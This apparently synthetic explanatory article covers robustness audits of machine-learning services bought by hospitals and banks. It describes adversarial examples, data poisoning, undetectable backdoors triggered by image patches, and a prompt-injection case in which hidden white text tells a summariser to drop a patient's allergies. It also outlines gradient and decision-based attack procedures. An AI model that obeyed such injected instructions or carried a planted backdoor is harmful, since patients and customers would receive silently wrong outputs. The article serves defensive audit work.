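# Third-party robustness audits of machine-learning services bought by hospitals, banks and other organisations without security specialists

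## Buyers, providers and the ways a purchased model can be attacked

A robustness audit of a machine-learning service is an independent examination of whether the service still gives correct answers when someone tries to make it fail. Machine learning produces software from examples. A company might collect a hundred thousand chest X-rays labelled with radiologists' findings, then run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model's outputs match the findings. Few hospitals and banks train their own models. They buy them instead, and many have no employee who could tell whether an attacker could make the model give wrong answers.

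The buyer is the organisation that uses the purchased service on its own patients or customers. The provider built or hosts the model and sells access to it. The auditor is independent of both and judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the service. Patients and account holders bear much of the harm when a model fails, but they usually sign none of the contracts.

### How organisations buy models

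Much of the trade grew out of the cost of training. Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud*, describe how small businesses that cannot afford the necessary processors send the work to cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and often run the finished model there too. The usual name for this is machine learning as a service. The buyer's software sends a record over the internet and an answer comes back. Other providers ship the model for installation on the buyer's own machines. A model can also arrive inside something else, such as an X-ray machine or a banking package, and then the buyer may not know it is there. Contracts vary, but control usually falls out like this:

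| Form of purchase | Weights | Updates | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted behind an interface | On the provider's computers | The provider makes them, at any time | The provider holds them; the buyer has only what it recorded itself |
| Installed on the buyer's machines | In a file on the buyer's premises, often encrypted | The provider issues them; the buyer's staff apply them or leave them on automatic | The buyer holds them, if logging is on |
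| Embedded in a device or larger product | Inside the product, under the manufacturer's control | The manufacturer sends them with other software changes | In the product, often readable only by the manufacturer's engineers |

A further difficulty with embedded models is that the manufacturer may have bought the model from a company the buyer has never heard of. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and put them to 128 practitioners. Their replies added one more requirement, which was attention to external components and supply chains.

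Two invented buyers serve as examples. A district hospital has more chest X-rays than its radiologists can read promptly, so it buys a triage model. The model runs on a server in the hospital and marks each new image urgent or routine, and the urgent ones go to the top of the list. If it marks a collapsed lung as routine, the patient may wait until morning. A regional bank buys a hosted fraud-scoring model. For every card payment, the bank sends the provider a record (amount, merchant category, time, device, age of the account), receives a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the payment if the score is above 0.9. A wrong score can let a fraudulent payment through or block an honest customer's payment. Both buyers have competent IT staff who can patch servers and reset passwords but have never attacked a model.

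### What an attacker can do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains the most widely used catalogue of attacks. An audit of a model bought by a hospital or bank could cover six kinds of attack.

In an altered-input attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, a thief with a stolen card splits one large purchase into four smaller ones at a shop in a harmless category, so that the bank's fraud score stays below 0.9.

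Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training examples. If the provider retrains its model on the bank's past payments, a fraud ring can spend months making small purchases that nobody disputes, all in the same odd pattern, so that the next version scores that pattern as safe.

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in training, that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger. *BadNets* (2017) described the risk of outsourcing training to a malicious party. In its attack, the trainer adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels, so that the model later gives the attacker's label to any image with the patch. In a hospital's model, a bright square in the corner of an X-ray could turn every finding into "routine". All other images would get normal answers, so the model would pass the hospital's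 own accuracy check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of a bank whose loan classifier approves anyone who makes a minute change to the requested amount. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a provider can plant backdoors the user will never detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same concern, because users can check a model's simple properties after training but guarantees about the worst case are hard to confirm. In these cases the provider may be the attacker, which limits what its own test results can prove.

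In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by submitting many records, collecting the scores it returns and training a substitute on both. A rival company might do this to save development costs, and a fraud ring might do it to practise attacks on the copy, where failed attempts go undetected. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards another attack.

In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on than on new ones, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was in the training data. If the triage model's training images all came from a clinic for one rare lung disease, learning that a person's image was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

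Prompt injection affects products built on language models, which take in their instructions and the material they process as a single stream of text. Suppose the hospital adds an assistant that summarises referral letters. Someone could hide an instruction to omit the patient's allergies in a letter, using white text on the white page, and the doctor might not notice that the summary had changed. Because no current defence stops every injection technique, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model handles untrusted text.

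Different attacks harm different parties. Extraction costs the provider money, while membership inference may expose former patients of another hospital. A buyer that orders "a security audit" without naming the attacks could pay for tests that mainly protect the provider and learn little about its own risks.

### Adversarial examples, stated exactly

Researchers have a precise definition for the altered input. Write f for the model, x for an input (an X-ray, as a list of pixel values) and y for the correct label. Let d be a change to the input. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

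‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

In other words, the change is no larger than ε, and the model's answer to the changed input is wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the definition for any measure of distance, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies it to medical images, using a norm to measure distance.

A norm, written with the double bars, expresses the size of a whole list of changes as one number. Suppose d changes three pixels by 3, −1 and 0 grey levels. The maximum norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign, which is 3. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 3.2. Some researchers count the altered pixels, here 2. The limit ε is the attacker's budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a budget of 4/255 under the maximum norm,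 half the 8/255 common for everyday photographs. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, 4/255 lets every pixel change by up to four levels.

Slight changes to the pixels of a medical image are mostly harmless to a radiologist's reading, but they can mislead a model because the attacker chooses the direction of each change separately. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute whether lightening or darkening each pixel pushes the model towards error, and then shift all the pixels at once. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports such an attack on a diagnostic image classifier. With no pixel moved by more than 2.1% of the intensity range, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. With a limit of 15%, accuracy was 43.3%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The test set had only 150 images, so the true accuracy behind the 62.0% figure could plausibly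 be anywhere from 54% to 70%, but the fall is far larger than that uncertainty.

Pixel budgets suit images because all pixels share one scale and almost any combination of values is still an image. A small enough change also doesn't alter the true finding, since a radiologist would still see the same lung. The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a human would notice the change. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) goes beyond established attack types and examines whether a classifier can fail on an altered image that is still a plausible radiograph.

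The stand-in does not work for the bank's payment records, because an amount in dollars and a merchant code have no common scale, and a code cannot change by 2%. It matters more which fields the thief can change than whether the altered record resembles the original, because nobody is looking at the record and the thief cares only about getting the goods. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists merchant categories, device data and self-reported income among the fields an attacker can often manipulate, and date of birth and account age among the fixed ones. Hospital records have fixed fields too; *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, mentions age and blood type.

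Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, express this as two mathematical conditions. The first uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per field, to keep the change d at zero in every field the attacker cannot control. The second requires x + d to be a valid record. A loan's monthly instalment, for instance, follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14, so a record that shows $340 is invalid, and the bank's software can reject it before the model scores it.

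The two conditions greatly change the results. On public loan data from Lending Club, a US lender, Zeng and colleagues first attacked a neural network without enforcing the rules and then discarded the invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they enforced the rules at every step and changed only the fields a borrower controls, they got 2,832.3 successes on the same budget. An auditor who used the first method would have passed a model that is highly vulnerable to the second.

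A robustness test can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* holds that a model which fails under a norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks as well. That is reasonable for images, but Zeng and colleagues got a different result on a set of online payments. They measured how well a network ranked frauds above honest payments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.433 without an attack and 0.075 under an unrestricted one. It scored 0.412 when a cautious mask froze the fields a payer could not plausibly alter, because it relied mostly on information the attacker could not change. The test still keeps a norm budget on top of the two conditions, and Zeng and colleagues concede that the budget does not measure what an attack would cost a criminal.

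Someone has to write down the rules and the mask. The 2025 literature review found 14 studies in which researchers wrote them by hand from knowledge of the field. According to the review, incomplete rules can let invalid attacks through or narrow the search too much. The bank's own fraud staff probably know more about this part of an audit than the auditor does.

### Failures without an attacker

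A purchased model may do worse after its inputs change, even if nobody intends harm. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machine with one that produces slightly darker images, or a bank might take over a smaller rival whose customers are older and shop at different hours. Owotogbe and colleagues class these as matters of non-adversarial robustness, and stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another.

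A model can fail often even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues took a standard image network that classified 90.68% of colon-tissue images correctly, applied random corruptions, and recorded how often the answer stayed right. The figures were 62.84% and 76.83% for the two directions of brightness change, and 40.20% for motion blur. They argue that measuring the probability of a correct answer in this way is closer to medical practice than searching for the worst case. That seems right for changes caused by a new scanner, but the measure is a poor guide for the bank, because thieves do not pick their changes at random and will repeat whatever worked.

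*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) adapts a risk-scoring method from radiation oncology for hospitals. The method scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. In the paper's example of an imaging department, a non-robust model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, compared with 30 for improper input and 5 for a hardware failure. The paper sets the model's frequency score at 3 on the explicit assumption that nobody attacks the system. Without that assumption, it is unclear what the score should be, because the frequency of attacks depends on who stands to gain from them.

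They propose that the vendor state a threat model as part of the device's official scope. A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. They write that a clinic that does not get this information has to assume the worst.

### Tests, audits and certificates

Once a threat model is specified, a provider can make a robustness claim that someone else can check. For example, it could tell the hospital that this version of the triage model classifies at least 85% of chest X-rays correctly when an attacker changes each pixel by at most four grey levels.

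ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for such checks, defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Running one attack on 1,000 X-rays and reporting 71% accuracy is a test. An audit gathers information and evaluates it against requirements fixed in advance. The hospital's auditor would also check whether the 1,000 images resemble the hospital's own and whether the attack was strong, and would then judge whether the robustness claim holds. What the auditor can check depends on access, which ranges from sending queries to inspecting weights and internal documents.

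Certification is a formal statement by a third party that the product fulfils the requirements. If the provider issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. An audit can end without either. ISO/IEC points out that such a statement is not a contractual or legal guarantee.

Penetration testers have permission to break in by whatever route works, usually through the networks, accounts and software around the model. They may succeed through an unpatched server without ever giving the model an altered X-ray. The hospital could easily have a clean penetration-test report and know nothing about how its triage model behaves under attack. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding systems to conventional cybersecurity. They use the term "red teaming" for a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods.

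A first-party assessment comes from the provider, a second-party assessment from someone with an interest as a user, and a third-party assessment from someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The category depends on who controls the assessment, so a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its direction is doing first-party work, and a security firm that the hospital hires and directs is doing second-party work. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who enforce product laws on consumers' behalf as second parties.

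## Whether a buyer needs an outside assessment

The argument that a hospital or bank should pay for an outside robustness audit has four premises:

1. Someone has a motive to make the model fail, and the means to do it.
2. The buyer's own staff cannot find the weakness.
3. The provider's assurance that the model is robust is not good enough.
4. An outsider can find the weakness for less than the harm it would otherwise be expected to cause.

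A buyer has better uses for the money if any of these conditions is false. Surveys show fairly well what hospitals test, but the evidence about attackers comes mostly from laboratory experiments and cases of ordinary fraud.

### Who would attack

The best-known argument that people have a motive to attack medical models is about money. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) looks at how American doctors get paid. A doctor or hospital sends the insurer a claim with a code for each diagnosis and treatment, and the insurer's software, which increasingly uses machine learning, checks the claim for fraud. Many doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to suit that software. Some upcode, which means billing for a more expensive service than they performed. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a professional body,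 advised doctors not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for obese patients, because insurers were likely to reject the combination, and to bill for component conditions such as high blood pressure instead.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected this contest to extend to images. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could send a picture of someone else's melanoma. The insurer might then check that each picture comes from the right patient. The dermatologist would then photograph the right mole and change the pixels slightly, so that the model classifies it as melanoma and a human reviewer notices nothing. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care.

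In that example a doctor attacks an insurer's model, so it gives insurers more reason to worry than it gives hospitals. But hospitals now use models for billing too. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 53% of US hospitals used AI to simplify or automate billing in 2025, and 45% used it to suggest billing codes from patients' charts. If a company tuned such a tool to maximise accepted claims, the tool could exploit weaknesses in the insurer's model even if nobody planned an attack.

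It is easier to show that someone could attack a medical model than that someone would want to. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers and attacked them with image changes too small for a person to see. One classifier, which looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, was correct on 94.9% of unaltered images. When the researchers used the model's weights to compute the changes, its accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead computed the changes on a second model, trained independently to the same design, the first model's accuracy on the altered images was 15.1%. An attacker may therefore not need access to a hospital's model if they can guess its design, and guessing is easier because many medical imaging models start from the same few public networks.

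Attacks succeed less often when the attacker knows less. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests with more realistic gaps in the attacker's knowledge, in which no more than 33% of attacks succeeded. The paper makes the fullest case against spending money on robustness.

In *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) worked through an example of a falsified health-insurance claim. A patient with a benign breast tumour wants the insurer's model to call it malignant, because the payout is larger. The researchers trained a network on a public collection of mammograms, using 64 images of benign tumours and 52 of malignant ones, plus rotated copies. They then altered images to fool the network, gradually raising the limit on how much each pixel could change. Accuracy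 was 95.9% on unaltered images and fell to 92.7% with a limit of 0.001, 69.1% with 0.005 and 51.2% with 0.010. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as they usually do, 0.005 is little more than one grey level in 256. Larger changes fooled the model more often, but a reviewer was also more likely to notice them.

They wrote the attack themselves and observe that doing so can take few resources. However, they used only 116 original images, a very small sample, and tested their own model outside any insurer's system. A real claim for cancer treatment would normally include a biopsy report, which altering the image would not change.

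There are few publicly documented attacks on deployed models. Raff and colleagues went through the case studies in MITRE Atlas, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, added some well-known research that claimed to be practical, and ended up with eight cases. None involved a hospital's or a bank's model, and most were the work of researchers. The closest to the bank's problem was a theft from a Chinese government tax office that used facial recognition to validate invoices. The thieves stole photographs, animated them with deepfake software to pass the check as other people, and took $77 million.

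That count is a weak guide to the bank's risk in 2026, because most of the cases date from 2021 or earlier. Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as a thief learning by trial and error that four small purchases score lower than one large one. Some successful attacks probably go unnoticed too. Kiener (2020) points out in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that an altered input leaves the model itself unchanged, so an investigator will find no trace there. Even without the count, the bank's attackers clearly have a motive, since people try to get fraudulent payments past it every day. It is much harder to name anyone who would profit if the hospital's model marked a collapsed lung as routine.

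### What buyers test now

Most hospitals test the models they buy, at least for accuracy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national American Hospital Association survey, focusing on hospitals that used predictive AI, meaning software that classifies patients or scores their risk. In 2024, 82% of these hospitals had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated some after installation. Respondents at another 15% did not know whether their hospital had checked accuracy.

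Small buyers do much less checking. Only 41% of independent hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used the same survey, found that 32.6% of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks for most of their models, and 46.7% did all three.

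The survey question covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation but not attacks, so a hospital that had paid someone to attack its models could not have reported it. Probably few had, because a hospital that has not checked whether a model is accurate on its own patients has probably not checked what the model does with altered X-rays. Most hospitals also did not name IT staff when the association asked who was accountable for evaluating models. IT staff were the least common answer, named by 41% of hospitals, while 66% named a special committee and 60% named department heads.

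Meanwhile, hospitals have more AI tools to test. Richwine and colleagues report that by 2025, 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. Of those, 73% got all of these tools from sources other than their patient-record software supplier. Many therefore have another provider to assess, often a specialist firm they haven't worked with for long.

Banks have a better structure for this work. Chang and colleagues describe best practice for quantitative models in finance as three lines of defence: front-line staff, a risk-management team and internal auditors. At a small bank, though, all three may lack anyone who has attacked a model. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 sample of 28 companies in 11 industries, of which only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

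The bank can still do some testing itself, because its fraud team knows how thieves behave and it can send the provider any record it likes and see the score. If the contract allows it, the team could take last year's confirmed frauds, split the amounts or change the merchant category, and see which scores drop below 0.9. This would find crude weaknesses with little effort, but would miss any that take a systematic search over many fields at once. The hospital cannot do the same, because its radiologists cannot work out by eye which invisible changes would mislead the model.

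### Why the provider's assurance falls short

A provider knows far more about its model than any buyer does, and it would lose customers if a failure were publicised. But it also has reasons not to work on robustness. Raff and colleagues report that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and that the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Hospitals mostly check accuracy, so a provider that gave up two points of accuracy for robustness would look worse in the one comparison its customers are likely to make.

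A provider that tests its own model also chooses the attack method. It could in good faith choose a weak one, like the method that missed almost every workable attack on the Lending Club loan data, and report that it found few successful attacks.

Even a careful and honest provider can pass on a model that somebody else has corrupted. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ways an attacker might poison medical AI. In one, the attacker poisons a foundation model (a large general model that other products build on) at the company that makes it. The paper estimates that the damage would reach 50 to 200 institutions at once and stay hidden for more than a year.

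All eight scenarios are analytical. Abtahi and colleagues constructed them from 41 published studies and say explicitly that they are projections and not documented incidents. Some have experiments behind them and others have almost nothing:

| Scenario | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insider poisons an X-ray model through the hospital's image archive | Poisoning studies, plus analysis of hospital workflow | Medium |
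| Insider gives false feedback to a clinical language model | Poisoning studies, plus known patterns in language models | Medium |
| Insider gives false feedback to an operating-room scheduler | Research on reinforcement learning | Medium |
| One corrupt hospital poisons a model that several hospitals train jointly | Studies of joint training, plus its growing use | Medium |
| Fake patients feed scripted histories to an AI note-taker | None; no precedent | Low |
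| Insider alters past organ-allocation records | Extrapolation | Low |
| Insider alters past records of triage in a crisis | Speculation | Low |
| Attacker poisons a foundation model at the vendor | A published study, plus the SolarWinds breach | Medium |

None has the highest rating, which would require direct support from experiments relevant to health care. The experiments do support the claim that as few as 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a model, typically with a success rate of 60% or more, and that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In the paper's opening illustration, an insider needs about 250 images in a training set of a million, or 0.025%. A provider that trains on X-rays from dozens of hospitals therefore can't rely on the size of its dataset to protect against a few poisoned images.

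The figure of 50 to 200 institutions has no such backing. It is based on an analogy with SolarWinds, a network software company whose routine updates carried attackers' code to thousands of customers in 2020. The analogy is reasonable, since hospitals also install vendors' updates on trust, but nobody has measured how far a poisoned medical model would spread.

A provider's own assurance is not enough, because an insider could poison the training data without the provider knowing. The provider would then sincerely give every customer the same worthless assurance. An outside auditor might not find the poisoning either. Some backdoors are provably undetectable to a user who tests the finished model, and for those the buyer would need evidence about how the provider handled its data.

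### The case against paying for robustness

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models, and they begin with a calculation. Write A for the ordinary model's accuracy, z for the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p for the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks give the robust model no extra trouble, and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model then gets a share 1 − A + pA of all inputs wrong, and the robust model gets 1 − A + z wrong. So the robust model is better only if

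z < pA.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, which is 0.95 percentage points lower. Because the robust model also costs more to train, the accuracy it needs is higher still.

Errors do not all cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, and a court can make them. A thief will have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

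z < rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With r = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points and still be worth having. The result depends heavily on r and p, and a bank can at least estimate both from its fraud losses.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for the hospital. Suppose one X-ray in 100,000 is an attack and the robust model is one percentage point less accurate. Over 100,000 images, the hospital would accept about 1,000 extra ordinary errors to stop one attack. The attack would have to do 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary missed finding to justify that trade-off.

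Raff and colleagues then judge how likely each kind of attack is for an average company. They rate altered inputs from an outsider as realistic. They consider membership inference and model theft solvable by other means, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that the model's answers reveal little about any one person's record. They consider attacks impractical if they require full knowledge of the model, because someone with that much access has easier options. For example, anyone who can get into a hospital's systems and alter a scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

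Raff and colleagues also rate poisoning as unrealistic, which is hard to reconcile with Abtahi and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later tampering shows. But Abtahi and colleagues have in mind a technician who submits bad images as part of the job, and a signature would not reveal that those images were bad. Raff and colleagues do mention corrupt labellers, and say that several people should label each example. The rest of the disagreement is about how often poisoning happens, and neither side has data on this. The experiments show that poisoning can work, and Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their risk ratings are their own judgement.

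For altered inputs, they advise changing what surrounds the model. A company can require identification from anyone who uses the service, add hand-written rules, and retrain regularly so that older attacks stop working. It can also have people carefully re-check a random sample of the model's answers, which puts a rough upper limit on p. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals. The imaging machine would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, when it takes the picture, and a later mismatch would reveal that someone had changed the image. But the hash would miss tampering that happens before the picture is taken. In the 2018 experiments, a patch computed on another model and pasted onto the image cut the chest classifier's accuracy to 9.7%. An attacker could fix such a patch to the lens of a camera, and the fingerprint would still match because the patch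 was already in the picture when the hash was computed.

Raff and colleagues think robustness is sometimes worth paying for. They name governments, banks and other financial institutions, and commercially successful suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products. Their case studies add situations where thieves have already stolen the model or its data, and where the provider ships the model to customers, any of whom could take it apart. Researchers got malicious files past the antivirus program Cylance in the second way, by studying the product until they knew which harmless-looking text to add.

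Raff and colleagues oppose buying robustness by default. For organisations in these groups, they recommend starting with a risk assessment, done by employees or an outside specialist, to find out which models face plausible attacks. A buyer with no specialist of its own, such as the bank, would have to get this assessment from outside.

The bank is plainly on their list. A sensible assessor would start with the rules around the fraud score, checking whether anything stops a card that makes four purchases in ten minutes at the same shop, and whether the bank phones the customer before a large transfer to a new account. If such rules already block the tricks that fool the model, the bank can accept a weaker model. Only attacks that get past both the model and the rules justify paying for a more robust model or changing provider.

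The hospital is not on the list. Raff and colleagues suggest that hospitals have been spared because ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, earns criminals more for less effort. Cheap safeguards would also provide much of the protection the hospital needs. It could have a radiologist look at every "routine" image within a few hours, and re-read a random sample with particular care. Those measures would catch a collapsed lung that the model missed, whether or not an attack caused the error.

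By Raff and colleagues' criteria, however, the provider of the X-ray model should be testing it against attacks. The provider supplies many hospitals and installs the model on their servers, so a determined attacker needs to get a copy from only one of them. One good test would serve all the provider's customers.

The price an audit can justify changes accordingly. Amerirad and colleagues give the usual rule, that a defence is worth buying if it costs less than the severity of the attacks multiplied by their frequency. Some invented numbers show how this works:

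| | Bank | One hospital | 100 hospitals with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a successful attack | $400,000 | $5 million | $5 million at each |
| Chance per year | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 at each |
| Value of an audit that halves the chance | $40,000 | $2,500 | $250,000 |

On these figures, the bank could pay for some weeks of a specialist's time and the hospital for perhaps a day or two. An audit's value also depends on whether somebody acts on the findings. Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2018 that weaknesses in medical software can persist for years because hospitals struggle to update it. If AI agents make audits cheap, an audit will be worth its price to more buyers, but the same agents would also make attacks cheaper.

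An average can also understate risks that patients care about. Kiener argues that doctors should sometimes tell patients about the risk of an attack on medical AI, even when an attack is unlikely. He draws on a British legal case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, after which scholars argued that a risk of paralysis well below 1% may still need disclosing. Patients might not accept a hospital's decision to count a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death as a small sum of money.

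Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues saw a reasonable case for waiting, since rules written too early could lock hospitals into defences against the wrong attacks. Raff and colleagues expect that case to weaken, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in as organisations fix their ordinary security. They therefore want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan.

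### Whether accuracy checks should come first

A hospital manager might object that attacks are a distraction from ordinary failures, which happen every day. A third of the hospitals that use models do none of the basic checks on most of them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of AI in hospitals, reports that a model with 96% accuracy on past data may do significantly worse in practice. It describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model that scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If the district hospital reads 50,000 X-rays a year and its triage model is five percentage points less accurate than the provider advertised, the model will make 2,500 extra errors a year, more than any plausible attacker would cause.

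This objection is largely right for the hospital. The check is also inexpensive, because the hospital's own radiologists can label a few hundred recent images and compare their answers with the model's. Everson and colleagues describe this kind of local evaluation as a way to limit inaccuracies that early validation studies may miss. If the hospital has no local accuracy figures, an outside assessor should produce them before attempting any attacks on the model.

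Accuracy checks cannot show whether a classifier is vulnerable to attack, however many images the hospital uses. The chest classifier in the 2018 experiments would have passed any such check with 94.9% accuracy, yet it got every image wrong under attack. Ordinary errors are also scattered across patients, whereas an attacker who finds a profitable error will repeat it until somebody notices.

Unlike the hospital, the bank learns about ordinary errors without a special study, because customers dispute the fraudulent payments it let through and complain about the honest ones it blocked. A good result on last year's payments is weaker evidence than it looks, since the thieves in those records had not yet adapted to the current model. The hospital should therefore pay first for a test of accuracy, and the bank for a test of what a thief could get past the model.

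## What a robustness audit can establish

If the bank asks an auditor whether its fraud model is robust, the auditor cannot answer until the bank says which attacks it has in mind and how many failures it would accept. Owotogbe and colleagues hold that a robustness assessment has to specify its object, the behaviour that object should keep, the conditions under which it should keep it, and an acceptance criterion, meaning the result that counts as a pass. Claims for the two invented buyers might look like this:

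| Part of the claim | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 4.2 of the triage model, with the software that resizes the images | The fraud score together with the bank's own blocking rules |
| Behaviour | Urgent X-rays stay marked urgent | Fraudulent payments stay blocked |
| Conditions | An attacker who has the weights changes each pixel by up to four grey levels | A thief changes the amount, time, device and merchant category, and sees only whether the payment goes through |
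| Acceptance criterion | At least 85% of 1,000 urgent X-rays from the hospital's archive | At least 95% of last year's confirmed frauds, with 50 attempts at each |

A model can meet a broadly worded claim while failing on the cases that matter most. Suppose the provider's 85% claim covered all chest X-rays, and one in ten was urgent. A model that marked every urgent X-ray as routine under attack, but got the rest right, would score 90% and pass. The claim in the table covers only urgent X-rays, so the same model would score zero.

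An audit also has to define carefully which system it tests. The hospital's software shrinks each X-ray before the model receives it, so an auditor who gives the model images that have already been shrunk will miss any fault in that step. The bank's claim covers its blocking rules as well as the score, because an attack matters only if it gets past both.

### What practitioners expect of an audit

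The fullest list of what an audit should contain comes from Owotogbe and colleagues, who asked practitioners to rate each requirement. The researchers drew the first 43 requirements from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records. Of the 1,720 people they invited to rate the list, 128 sent usable replies. About 81% of all ratings were in agreement, and each requirement had at least 71% agreement.

Several of the requirements restrict what an auditor may conclude. If the auditor runs out of time or computing power, the conclusion covers only what the auditor tested. The auditor may not credit a defence until a test shows that it works. The report should disclose who chose the auditor and who pays, and the auditor should reassess the claim after the model is retrained or a new attack is published.

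The 44th requirement, on external suppliers, came from two respondents. Under it, the auditor must identify the outside models, data, software and services that the product depends on, and determine what would happen if one of them failed or changed. If the auditor cannot examine a supplier's component, the auditor must state in the report how that limits the conclusion. For example, if the bank's fraud model relies on another company's device-recognition service, an auditor with no access to that service cannot confirm that the model handles payments from disguised devices correctly. Nobody rated this requirement, because the researchers added it after the survey.

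The ratings are weak evidence that the list is right. About 81% of the respondents had at most three years' experience in assessing robustness, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. People also tend to say yes when asked whether an audit should check its data. Nobody has used the list in a real audit or tested whether two auditors who follow it would reach the same conclusion. Deloitte, which sells audits, helped fund the work but had no part in the design or analysis. A buyer can still use the list to spot what an audit report leaves out.

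### Attacking the model

The usual way to test a claim is to attack the model and count how often the attack works. An auditor who has the weights will normally start with projected gradient descent. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

x_new = P(x_old + α · sign(∇L)).

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient, ∇L, shows for each pixel whether lightening or darkening would raise the loss. On an X-ray, the attack works like this:

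1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the limit allows. This is the projection, P.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often 20 times or more, and check whether the model's answer is now wrong.

Ignoring the noise, a pixel that starts at grey level 100, with a limit of four levels and a step of one, reaches 104 after four steps if the gradient points towards a lighter value every time. The fifth step takes it to 105, and the projection returns it to 104.

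A decision-based attack needs only the model's final answers, not its gradients. To get a collapsed lung marked as routine, the attacker starts from a different X-ray that the model already marks as routine and gradually shifts it towards the image of the collapsed lung, keeping each change only if the answer is still "routine". After thousands of queries, the result may look almost identical to the collapsed lung and still be marked as routine. A thief with a stolen card also sees only whether a payment goes through, but the bank will usually cancel the card long before the thousandth attempt.

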